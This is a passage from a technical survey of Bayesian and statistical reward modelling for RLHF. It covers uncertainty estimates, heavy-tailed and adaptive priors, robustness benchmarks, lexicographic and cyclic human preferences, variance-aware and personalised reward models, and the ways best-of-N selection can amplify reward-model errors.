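The linear head's uncertainty estimates also have two technical problems. First, to save computation, *RewardUQ* leaves out the weights p(1 − p) when it sums the information from the comparisons. Each comparison then has a weight of 1, although the correct weight is at most 0.25. In directions that the data determine well, this makes the standard deviation too small by a factor of at least 2, and by a factor of 7.5 if the typical reward difference is 4. Second, the printed formula for fitting the head adds a penalty with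 strength λ to the average loss, while the covariance formula adds the same λ to a sum over comparisons. With 62,000 comparisons, the fit therefore implies a prior precision 62,000 times as high as the covariance does, unless the code corrects for this.

The method computes a separate interval for each answer and combines the two to bound the choice probability. This makes the bound wider than necessary, because answers to the same prompt share an uncertain offset that widens both intervals even though it cancels in the comparison. The ensembles have a similar problem, because each member can learn a different additive constant. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem with a penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero.

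Errors in the standard deviation matter if a training algorithm uses it to avoid uncertain answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a cautious reward of μ − s²/(2c) for a Gaussian posterior, where μ is its mean, s is its standard deviation and c is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. If s is half its correct value, the deduction is a quarter of what it should be. The general formula behind this result requires an exponential average that is infinite for posteriors with polynomial tails. Hahami and colleagues suggest using quantiles when the tails are heavy, and a reward model with Cauchy coefficients would probably need them.

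In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate quantiles directly and adjust the intervals on held-out data. They guarantee that the intervals contain the intended share of rewards on average, without a Gaussian assumption or known smoothness. But this guarantee requires new answers to resemble the held-out ones, and they may stop doing so as the policy changes. A stronger guarantee, for individual answers, assumes that the network estimates the quantiles consistently, so it still depends on a suitable level of complexity. The method trains on scored answers instead of comparisons.

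### The missing experiment

No preprint seems to apply a heavy-tailed adaptive prior for the reward function to human comparisons, in either a theorem or an experiment, though relevant work may exist in a neighbouring field such as psychometrics. The closest published work uses priors for other purposes. *VRM* (2026) puts priors on hidden variables that describe the prompt and the answer. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) puts a fixed prior on the choice probability, which can be uniform between 0 and 1. Neither prior concerns how quickly the reward varies. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) fits a Gaussian process to users' choices between robot trajectories, but does not establish that the model's level of detail adapts.

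The nearest theorem concerns the distribution of players' strengths. In *A Bayesian nonparametric approach for generalized Bradley-Terry models in random environment*, Le Corff, Lerasle and Vernet (2018) assume that each player's strength is drawn at random from an unknown density, and they observe only match results. Their prior is a mixture of Gaussian densities with random centres and a random width. The posterior adapts to the smoothness β of the unknown density, with a bound close to n^(−β/(2β+1)) when the prior on the width is suitable. This bound is on the expected shortfall in log-likelihood, and they say one could expect the square of this rate for that quantity. They also require every outcome's probability to be above a fixed minimum, which for the Bradley-Terry model means bounded rewards. The equivalent result for a language model's answers would describe how many are good or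 bad, but not which ones.

An experiment to fill the gap could use human comparisons and one fixed embedding. It would test a heavy-tailed prior against a linear head, a Gaussian process whose length scale is estimated from the data, and networks whose size is chosen using held-out comparisons. A product basis on 4,096 coordinates is impossible, so the heavy-tailed prior could instead use the first few thousand principal components of a kernel evaluated on the embeddings. Every model would train on, say, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 comparisons and be evaluated by log-likelihood on new prompts. An adaptive prior should perform close to the best tuned alternative at every sample size without retuning.

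The test set could be fairly small. Suppose that two models' predicted reward differences are about 0.2 apart, one of the models is correct, and the favoured answer typically has an 80% chance of winning. The correct model's expected gain in log-likelihood over the other is then about 0.003 per comparison. With about 2,500 independent test comparisons, that gain would be two standard errors above zero.

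Real preferences have no known β, so the experiment would also need a simulated part. Researchers could keep the same prompts, answers and embeddings, but generate the labels from rewards whose smoothness they chose. If the heavy-tailed prior adapted to the simulated rewards but did no better than a linear head on the human labels, the embedding probably already makes the reward nearly linear. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the comparison with a general embedding and one from a trained reward model.

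## Where real preferences are not smooth

The adaptive priors described so far let a model learn how smooth a reward is, but they require a single reward function that explains people's choices, and many of the theorems also require that function to have no jumps. Human preferences may not meet these requirements. A one-word edit can reverse a judgement, people may refuse to trade one consideration against another, and their preferences may form cycles, which no reward function can represent. A better prior helps with jumps and with some kinds of priority among considerations, but not with cycles.

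### Small edits that reverse a judgement

Suppose an answer recommends 10 mg of a drug and an edit changes this to 100 mg. Only one character is new, but nearly everyone would prefer the original. The reward can still be smooth if the extra zero moves the answer's embedding a long way, but if the embedding barely moves, the reward must be very steep in that direction.

A Gaussian process with a long length scale makes such steepness almost impossible. Suppose the edit moves the vector by 0.01 and people prefer the original by 3 units of reward, so they choose it 95% of the time. With a length scale of 1 and a prior variance of 1, the prior standard deviation of the reward difference is only 0.01. After 1,000 comparisons of this pair, the most probable difference is 0.04, and the model predicts that people choose the original 51% of the time. A length scale of 0.01 would fit the pair, but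 the model would then learn almost nothing about an answer from comparisons of another answer 0.03 away.

Heavy-tailed priors on network weights fit abrupt changes in preference better than normal priors do. For example, two hidden units with output weights of 300 and −300 produce a ramp of height 3 and width 0.01. Outweighing the prior's penalty on those weights takes about 180,000 comparisons between items on opposite sides of the ramp if both weights have standard normal priors, but only about 46 if they have standard Cauchy priors.

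In higher dimensions the advantage can shrink, because the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers is a surface instead of a point. In the earlier example with one input and 10,000 observations, narrow bins near the jump cut the error from 0.10 to about 0.04. With ten inputs, they cut it only from 0.66 to 0.63, because so many cells touch the surface. A network might avoid this by learning one feature that detects the problem, such as a dangerous instruction, and placing the jump there. The theorems on compositional functions don't guarantee this, since they require every step to be smooth.

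### Jumps that are faults of the model

A reward model can also change abruptly where people's preferences do not. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a standard benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer counts as better. The edits are meant to preserve the meaning, or at least which answer is better. Some follow templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases, or target code, mathematics and safety. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, of which seven output a score and three are language models that name the better answer.

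Accuracy fell for models of every type and size, often to below 50%. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution gives its result in a LaTeX box and every wrong one gives it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The most accurate of the seven scoring models lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits.

Wu and colleagues then trained a more robust model on rated answers, so this part of their work concerns regression. For an answer y with rating s and an automatic paraphrase y′, they minimised

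(r(y) − s)² + 10 (r(y) − r(y′))².

In Bayesian terms, the second part treats each paraphrase as evidence that two rewards are equal, with ten times the precision of a rating. This also assumes smoothness, but between texts with the same meaning, and it does not use distance in the embedding.

| RewardBench subset | Standard model, original text | Standard model, edited text | Robust model, original text | Robust model, edited text |
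|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty improved accuracy on edited text in every subset except safety, and reduced accuracy on the original text in all four subsets. Wu and colleagues attribute the safety result on edited text to the lack of safety examples in the training data. Paraphrasing errors are another possible cause. If the paraphrasing model changes an important detail, the penalty teaches the reward model to ignore that detail, and Wu and colleagues could not strictly guarantee that the meanings matched. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the benchmark to compare robust training methods on Gemma and Qwen models.

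An adaptive prior would not have prevented the formatting error. If format and correctness always go together in the training data, a reward based on format fits the data as well as one based on correctness. Paraphrases help because they add information about which differences are irrelevant.

These experiments also can't show how often human preferences really jump, because they use edits that people should ignore. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to compare answers with copies that differ in a single fact, and measure how far that change moves the embedding. A strong preference between two answers whose embeddings are close together would be a real jump.

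### Priorities that people do not trade off

Some people may always prefer the safer of two answers, and consider helpfulness only when both are equally safe. Economists call this a lexicographic preference because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

No single reward can represent a strict priority between two continuous quantities, such as safety over helpfulness. Each level of safety would need its own interval of rewards, with room for all levels of helpfulness. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction, but there are more safety levels than fractions.

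If safety has only two levels, a single reward can rank answers correctly by giving safe ones a large bonus. This creates a jump in the reward, which heavy-tailed priors can help fit. But the predicted probabilities may still be wrong. Suppose people choose a dull safe answer over an unsafe one 95% of the time, and a helpful safe answer over the dull one 95% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model adds the two reward differences and predicts that the helpful safe answer beats the unsafe one 99.7% of the time. If people make mistakes about safety at a constant rate, the true figure is still 95%.

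Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, fit several rewards in order of priority. For reward i, the probability that A is significantly better than B is

P(A wins on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cᵢ(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − tᵢ))),

where cᵢ is the consistency of the choices and tᵢ is the smallest difference that counts. The probability that B wins on i has the same form, and whatever probability remains is that of a tie. With two rewards,

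P(A preferred to B) = P(A wins on 1) + P(tie on 1) · P(A wins on 2).

The data determine the rewards, their order and the thresholds.

Hüyük and colleagues ran their first test on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated expert's first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above a threshold, and the second was to shrink the tumour. From 1,000 comparisons, the two-reward model predicted 92.4% of new preferences correctly, compared with 89.1% for a single reward. However, the 92.4% figure had an error bar of 2.7 points over five repetitions, and the labels came from the same kind of model they were fitting. When they generated the preferences from a single reward instead, the two-reward model's advantage was smaller.

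The second test used real decisions about who received livers for transplant in the United States in 2019. Hüyük and colleagues compared each chosen patient with the others who could have received the organ. This gave 2.45 million comparisons, but they were far from independent because they came from only 3,942 organs, with about 622 comparisons for each. The features were each patient's need for a transplant and expected benefit from it, both measured in days of survival.

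With a single reward, one extra day of need was worth 1.6 days of benefit at every level. The two-reward model put need first, and no difference in benefit could outweigh a gap in need of more than 65 days. But this priority takes effect gradually. In the fitted model, a patient with 65 days' greater need but a much smaller benefit is preferred only about half the time, and one with 130 days' greater need about 71% of the time. Hüyük and colleagues did not report which model predicted the decisions better. They also point out that the American system offers organs according to how sick patients are, and clinicians may then decline an offer in the hope of a more beneficial one. The priority given to need may therefore reflect this procedure more than anyone's values.

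*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that a priority order is unavoidable when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. The reward must then have two parts, with the probability of staying safe compared first and the ordinary expected reward second. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which says that a small enough change in probability cannot reverse a strict preference. The condition is extreme, since it rules out a one-in-a-billion risk whatever the benefit. The paper takes the preferences as given and does not estimate them from comparisons.

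Lexicographic models still leave the smoothness of each reward unknown, so one could give every rᵢ an adaptive prior. The lower-priority rewards would be harder to learn, because only pairs that tie on the higher-priority ones provide information about them. If 20% of pairs tie on safety, the helpfulness reward is learned from a fifth of the data, which increases its error by about 70% at β = d = 1.

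### Cycles

Thresholds can also produce cycles of preference. Suppose A is slightly less safe than B, and B is slightly less safe than C, with both gaps too small to matter much. If A is the most helpful and C the least, people tend to prefer A to B and B to C. But the gap in safety between A and C is large enough to matter, so they prefer C to A. In a numerical example of this kind from Hüyük and colleagues, the probabilities of these three preferences are 53%, 53% and 56% if people break remaining ties at random.

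Suppose we fit a single reward to a stronger cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 1, so that people choose the favoured answer 73% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, every answer wins half its comparisons overall, because it wins 73% against one rival and 27% against the other. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model must predict the total number of wins for each answer. Equal rewards do this, and no other rewards fit as well, because the log-likelihood is strictly concave in the reward differences. The best reward is therefore the same for all three answers and predicts 50% for every pair.

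More data does not help. An adaptive prior over a single reward would only make the posterior concentrate on the constant reward sooner, so the model would become more certain that the answers are equally good, whether it used a Gaussian process, a heavy-tailed series or a network of any size.

With a suitable model and the right data, the cycle is easy to detect. The true probabilities improve the log-likelihood by 0.11 per comparison, so after 35 comparisons the data are typically about 50 times as likely under the cyclic model as under the constant one. But the data must include comparisons of all three pairs from the same three answers, so data with two answers per prompt cannot reveal a cycle among answers to the same prompt.

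Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every individual is consistent. If equal numbers of people rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, where apparent cycles in a model's choices may come from switching between coherent rankings.

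In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward can represent majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. They also prove that when at least three people rank the answers at random under a standard model, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

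A cycle can be unlikely among any three given answers and still be almost certain to appear in a large set. If three people each rank the answers at random, any given three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18 (5.6%). But 300 answers can be split into 100 separate triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is more than 99%. Real rankings are not completely random, so the probability for a particular triple could be much lower.

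### How often human preferences form cycles

None of these works measures how often people's comparisons of language-model answers form cycles. The closest evidence comes from other fields. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2020) cites a 2015 study of search-engine rankings, in which cases without an overall winner far outnumbered those with one, and substantial intransitivity in online video games. These results concern contests between algorithms or between players, not judgements about text.

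Random errors also produce cycles, so a raw count of cycles would not show whether people's preferences are truly cyclic. If people compare each pair in a triple of answers once and choose at random, 25% of triples will be cyclic. If the answers' rewards are one unit apart and people follow the Bradley-Terry model, 13% will be. If the preferences form a true cycle with log-odds of 1 for each pair, 41% will be. An observed rate of 15% could therefore come entirely from noise, and researchers would need repeated comparisons of the same pairs to rule that out.

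### A reward plus a cyclic part

Preferences need not be entirely cyclic or entirely free of cycles. Write s(A, B) for the log-odds that people prefer A to B, and f(A) for the average of s(A, B) over all answers B. Then

s(A, B) = f(A) − f(B) + c(A, B).

A reward can represent the difference f(A) − f(B), but not the cyclic part c, which averages to zero for every answer. For example, if A beats B with log-odds of 2, B beats C with 2, and A beats C with 1, the averages for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the differences between these averages from the log-odds leaves the earlier cycle. The best Bradley-Terry model ranks the answers correctly, but it predicts that A beats B 73% of the time and C 88% of the time, when the true figures are 88% and 73%. A cyclic part can therefore distort a reward model even when majority preferences contain no cycle.

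Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use this decomposition in a language-model preference model:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + v(A)ᵀ W v(B).

Each answer has a reward r and a vector v of length 1. The matrix W changes sign when transposed, so swapping answers A and B reverses the sign of the score. An earlier method, the General Preference Model, uses only the vectors.

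With two-dimensional vectors, each answer is a point on a circle, and the score depends on the angle from one point to the other. Three points 120° apart form a cycle. But an answer can beat only those within half a circle in one direction, so no fourth answer can beat all three. Extra dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle whose members can't all be beaten by a single answer. Giving each answer a separate reward solves this, because the winner's reward can be high enough to beat every answer in the cycle.

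One experiment used artificial preferences with a three-way cycle and a fourth answer that beat the other three. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% before rising towards 100%. A single reward would be expected to level off there, because it can get the three pairs involving the winner right but gets the other three right only by chance. The combined model passed this plateau sooner than the General Preference Model, whose two-dimensional version never learned the cycle.

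On RewardBench 2, the gains were small. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the base, the combined model scored 70.95%, compared with 70.10% for Bradley-Terry. With Gemma-2B, the scores were 57.63% and 55.93%. Most of the benchmark consists of picking the best of four answers, which does not require cyclic preferences, so the improvement may come from extra flexibility. One variant without the length constraint on v scored 71.25% with Llama, higher than either full version.

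The fitted model did not cleanly separate the reward from the cyclic part either. The cyclic part averages to zero only if the vectors do, but in one Gemma model their average was about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have captured some of the reward. For each prompt, subtracting the average vector from every vector would move that portion back into the reward without changing any prediction.

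### Priors on pairs of answers

A Bayesian model can allow cycles by putting the prior on s instead of r. Chau and colleagues use a Gaussian process with the kernel

k(A, C) k(B, D) − k(A, D) k(B, C)

for the covariance between s(A, B) and s(C, D), where k is an ordinary kernel on answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti credit this kernel to Pahikkala and co-authors (2010). With a suitable k, it can approximate any continuous, bounded pattern of preferences that reverses sign when the answers swap places and fades to zero far from the origin. Chau and colleagues report better performance than Chu and Ghahramani's single-reward model on all their real-world data sets, which they take as further evidence that inconsistent preferences are common. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) instead fits simulated inconsistent choices with several latent rewards.

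The drawback is that s has 2d inputs because it is a function of both answers. This doubling looked avoidable for single-reward models, but it is unavoidable here because what the model learns about A against B may not apply to A against C. At β = 1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, it worsens the minimax rate from 0.46 to 0.66, ignoring constants. With van der Vaart and van Zanten's random length scale, the model would still adapt to the smoothness of s.

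The combined model may offer a compromise. Its reward and the coordinates of v are each functions of one answer, so putting an adaptive prior on each should keep the faster d-dimensional rate if there are few coordinates. Huang and colleagues do not prove this, and their method has no prior that infers smoothness.

Modelling cyclic preferences also changes what the trained system should do. In the 73% cycle, if the system always gives the same answer, people prefer one of the others 73% of the time. Nash learning from human feedback trains the system to give a mixture of answers that no alternative beats on average, which here means giving each of the three equally often. Liu and colleagues prove that this method gives a mixture exactly when no answer beats all the others by majority, whereas fully optimising a reward tends to make the system give only one answer.

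## Where Gaussian assumptions about choices and values fail

Even when preferences contain no cycles, a standard reward model treats every answer as equally predictable. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models each use a fixed noise curve, so a joke that divides readers gets the same noise as a plain statement that everyone finds adequate. Some newer models output a variance for each answer as well as a mean, but most still assume that values follow a Gaussian distribution. That assumption can mislead when people disagree sharply or when an algorithm searches for the highest score.

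### A mean and a variance for each answer

Suppose that the value people place on answer i varies normally around a mean r_i with standard deviation s_i. If the values of two answers are independent, their difference is normal with mean r₁ − r₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². A person prefers answer 1 when the difference is positive, so

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

With means of 3 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, answer 1 wins 92% of the time. Raising one standard deviation to 3 reduces this to 74%.

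Doubling every mean reward r and every standard deviation s leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the numerator r₁ − r₂ and the denominator both double: √(4s₁² + 4s₂²) = 2√(s₁² + s₂²). In the ordinary Thurstone model, the fixed noise sets the unit of reward, but here the noise can scale with the reward. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that the same holds for any positive multiplier, and that adding a constant to every mean also has no effect, as in the ordinary model.

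The problem is worse when people compare only answers to the same prompt, because each prompt can have its own multiplier. The comparisons then cannot show whether people disagree more about one prompt than another. With one pair per prompt, the comparisons determine only one probability for each prompt, while the model produces two means and two standard deviations. Even after fixing the zero point and the unit, n answers to one prompt leave 2n − 2 unknowns and provide at most n(n − 1)/2 probabilities, which is too few unless n is at least four. A neural network still produces estimates because it shares parameters across prompts, but the split between mean and variance then depends heavily on the network's form.

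### Anchor labels

Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity with two extra yes-or-no labels for each answer, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Under the Gaussian model, the probability of exceeding threshold k is Φ((r − τ_k)/s). If z₁ and z₂ are the normal deviates of the two probabilities, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, with thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives s = 2 and r = 1. Doubling r and s would change the two probabilities to 77% and 60%, so we can distinguish the two cases from the labels.

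Fang and colleagues prove that the errors in r and log s both shrink at rate n^(−β/(2β+d)), the minimax rate for regression. Here n is the number of comparisons or of anchor labels, whichever is smaller, and β is the lower of the two functions' smoothness levels. The estimator must use about n^(d/(2β+d)) terms, which requires knowing β, so it does not adapt to unknown smoothness. The proof also relies mostly on the anchor labels. If their weight in the fit grows without limit, the comparisons drop out of the bound and the rate depends on the anchor labels alone.

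In the experiments, a reward model or a language-model judge, rather than people, supplied the anchor labels. The table gives accuracy for models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

| Training data | Model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| MultiPref | Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% |
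| MultiPref | Mean and variance, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance, no anchors | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mean and variance, with anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The variance alone helped little. The anchors raised RewardBench accuracy considerably, but on human preferences the anchored model was about a point worse than Bradley-Terry in one case and half a point better in the other. Some of the gain may come just from the information about answer quality in the judge's labels, which none of the baselines received.

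The meaning of s also depends on where the labels come from. If an external model always gives an answer the same score, that answer always gets the same anchor labels. The variance learned from those labels then reflects how hard the score is to predict, which may differ from how much people disagree.

### A logistic curve with Gaussian rewards

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also gives each answer a Gaussian reward, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry curve. It draws a reward for each answer, computes the logistic choice probability, and averages over the draws. Because the logistic curve has a fixed scale, doubling the means and standard deviations now changes the choice probability. With a mean difference of 2 and standard deviations of 1, the answer with the higher mean is chosen 82% of the time. Doubling both the difference and the standard deviations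 raises this to 88%.

This fixes the unit without extra labels, but the variance is still hard to learn. A mean difference of 1.5 with no variance gives 82%, and so does a difference of 2 with standard deviations of 1. A single pair is consistent with both, so telling them apart requires the pattern across many related comparisons.

As their measure of uncertainty, Sun and colleagues use the average overlap between an answer's reward distribution and those of other answers. For two answers with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the overlap is

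√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

An answer with an unusually high mean overlaps little with the rest, so it can count as certain even if its variance is large. Suppose the other answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical answer then has an overlap of 1, while one with mean 6 and standard deviation 3 has an overlap of 0.31. A penalty based on overlap would be larger for the typical answer. During training, the method compares each answer with recent ones, which should reduce this problem if all the scores rise together.

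The model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, against 82.9% for Bradley-Terry and 84.8% for an average of five Bradley-Terry models. As more of the training labels were reversed, its uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as it should. In reinforcement learning, the win rate of the system trained with Bradley-Terry peaked around step 600 and then declined, while the win rate with the new model rose for longer and peaked higher.

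### When the majority and the average disagree

A Gaussian distribution is symmetric, so its mean and median are equal. A Gaussian reward model therefore always assigns the higher average value to the answer that most people prefer, even though real disagreement can be asymmetric.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 point and 40% prefer B by 5. If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model scores A 0.41 higher than B. But A's value minus B's averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 across people, so B has the higher average value. A Gaussian with that mean and the same standard deviation as the actual differences, 2.9, predicts that A wins only 32% of the time. A Gaussian model that fits the observed 60% must therefore have a positive mean, when the true mean is negative.

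Noise in individual choices can change the result. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model on this scale, the 60% who slightly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while the other 40% almost always pick B. A then wins 44% of comparisons, so the pooled choices rank B first. For A to win overall, its supporters must pick it more than five times in six.

Averaging also assumes that a point of reward means the same to everyone. Choices alone do not establish this, because the unit of each person's rewards is arbitrary.

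Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) called the unrecorded influences on a choice, such as who made it, "hidden context". According to *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024), they showed that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit amounts to a Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. This is because, as described earlier, the fitted model must reproduce each answer's total wins when every pair appears equally often.

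A Borda count can contradict a majority preference because it depends on the other answers in the data. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted reward therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. If C were removed from the data, the fitted reward would rank A first.

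Siththaranjan and co-authors proposed models that predict a distribution of values for each answer, including the mean-and-variance model above. These models can show that people disagree about an answer, but not what a particular person wants.

### Rewards for individual people

Kobalczyk and colleagues let the reward depend on a few of each person's choices, which a network turns into a vector that the reward model takes as an extra input. They tested this model on simulated users of two types who disagree on half of all pairs, so no shared reward can predict more than 75% of choices. Accuracy was 75.2% with no examples, 88.2% with three and 97.2% with ten. The simulated users never made mistakes, so real people would probably have to supply more examples.

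Google DeepMind researchers take a more structured approach. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features*, represent person i's reward as

r_i = w_i1 φ₁ + w_i2 φ₂ + … + w_ik φ_k,

where the features φ are the same for everyone and the weights w differ. After learning the features from many people, the model only has to estimate k weights for a new person. With 10 features and 40 comparisons, the error √(k/n) is 0.5, ignoring constants. Learning a separate weight for each coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional embedding would take about 16,000 comparisons from that person to reach the same error.

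The error bound depends on the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons. For example, if a population splits 60–40 on a question, an estimate of the split from 20 raters has a standard error of 11 percentage points, however many comparisons each rater makes. In experiments with language models, the method's advantage over a single shared reward grew with the number of raters and with how much their preferences differed. The method also compared favourably with other ways of personalising rewards, including putting a person's earlier choices in the model's prompt.

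Personal weights don't remove the problem of unknown smoothness, because the smoothness of the shared features is also unknown and the method has no adaptive prior for them.

### Errors at the highest scores

Many systems generate N answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-N selection. As N grows, the winners come from a smaller fraction of top scores. At N = 64, half of all winners come from roughly the top 1%, so the reward model's average accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that users receive.

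Suppose an answer is equally likely to be good (true reward 1) or bad (true reward 0), and the model's score is the true reward plus a random error. The probability that a high-scoring answer is good depends on the error distribution. The table uses a standard deviation of 1 for Gaussian errors and a scale of 1 for Laplace and Cauchy errors.

| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
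|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 50.5% |

A bad answer needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score. If errors are Gaussian, the extra error becomes less likely as the score rises. If errors are Cauchy, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of whether the answer is good. A heavy-tailed prior does not necessarily produce such errors.

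Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general result for bounded true rewards and errors that do not depend on them. They write the expected true reward of the winner as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du,

where Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at score quantile u. With Gaussian errors, V(N) keeps rising towards the best possible reward. With Laplace errors, it levels off. With heavier tails such as Student's, it eventually returns to the average of a randomly chosen answer, so if any N beats random choice, some finite N is best. They cite earlier work on heavy-tailed reward errors by Kwa and co-authors (2024).

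Improvement under Gaussian errors is slow. If true rewards and errors are both standard normal, the winner's expected true reward is 1.1 at N = 10, 1.8 at N = 100 and 2.3 at N = 1,000. (True rewards are unbounded in this example, so they can keep rising.)

Gaussian errors can also do harm if bad answers have larger errors than good ones. If the standard deviation in the earlier example is 2 for bad answers and 1 for good ones, an answer that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being good, but one that scores 4 has a 14% chance, and one that scores 6 has less than a 0.1% chance. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection can end up worse than random choice in this way.

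A good estimate of each answer's variance could help here. Fang and colleagues ranked answers by r + s·Φ⁻¹(q), which deducts more from uncertain answers when q is below one half. In their best-of-N experiment, lower values of q selected answers that another reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored higher, so the result does not directly measure human preference.

### Tail failures in real reward models

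Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming, giving 65 combinations of task and model. Each model scored answers from public datasets with 32 answers per prompt. The true reward was whether an answer was verifiably correct, not whether people liked it.

In six of the combinations, all in the programming task MBPP+, the four highest-scoring answers were less accurate than the average for all 32. For one model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. For three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by N = 32.

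Heavy tails alone cannot explain those three cases. If errors are independent of quality and have the same distribution for every answer, the difference between two errors is symmetric around zero. The higher-scoring of two answers is then at least as good on average as a random one, however heavy the tails are. If selection does harm at N = 2, the errors must therefore depend on whether the program is correct. Giving the reward model a heavier-tailed noise distribution would not fix that dependence.

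The researchers also used half of the prompts to choose a limit on N and tested it on the other half. Nine of the 130 tests showed a clear benefit from the limit. The accuracy of the top-scoring answers predicted these cases very well, ranking a case that benefited above one that did not 98.3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 97.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The spread of the scores alone predicted poorly, so looking for heavy tails in a model's scores is not enough without knowing which high-scoring answers are actually good.

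The limits raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points across all combinations and 9.2 points in the six with bad top scores. The other models may still be unsafe at larger N. In simulations with Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, performance was still rising at N = 512, even though in theory it must eventually fall.

### A prior on whole reward distributions

A model can learn the shape of the distribution instead of assuming that values or errors are Gaussian. *Nonparametric Bayesian Optimization for General Rewards* (Zhang, Ren and Peng, 2026) does this with an infinite Gaussian process, which is a mixture of infinitely many random functions, each drawn from an ordinary Gaussian process. Each observed reward is the value of one of these functions plus a linear trend and Gaussian noise. The functions can have different values at the same input, so the distribution of rewards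 there can have several peaks or a long tail.

The data determine how many surfaces the model uses. After n observations, the next one comes from a new surface with probability c/(c + n) and from existing surface j with probability n_j/(c + n), where n_j is the number of observations already assigned to that surface. The parameter c has its own prior. The expected number of surfaces is about c·ln(n/c), or roughly nine for c = 1 and n = 10,000. Computation takes about log n times as long as for an ordinary Gaussian process.

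The model adapts to the shape of the reward distribution, not directly to the smoothness of its mean. Its surfaces use a Gaussian kernel with priors on the length scales. *Exploring and Exploiting Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper on the same model, reports near-minimax posterior contraction rates for a broad class of reward distributions.

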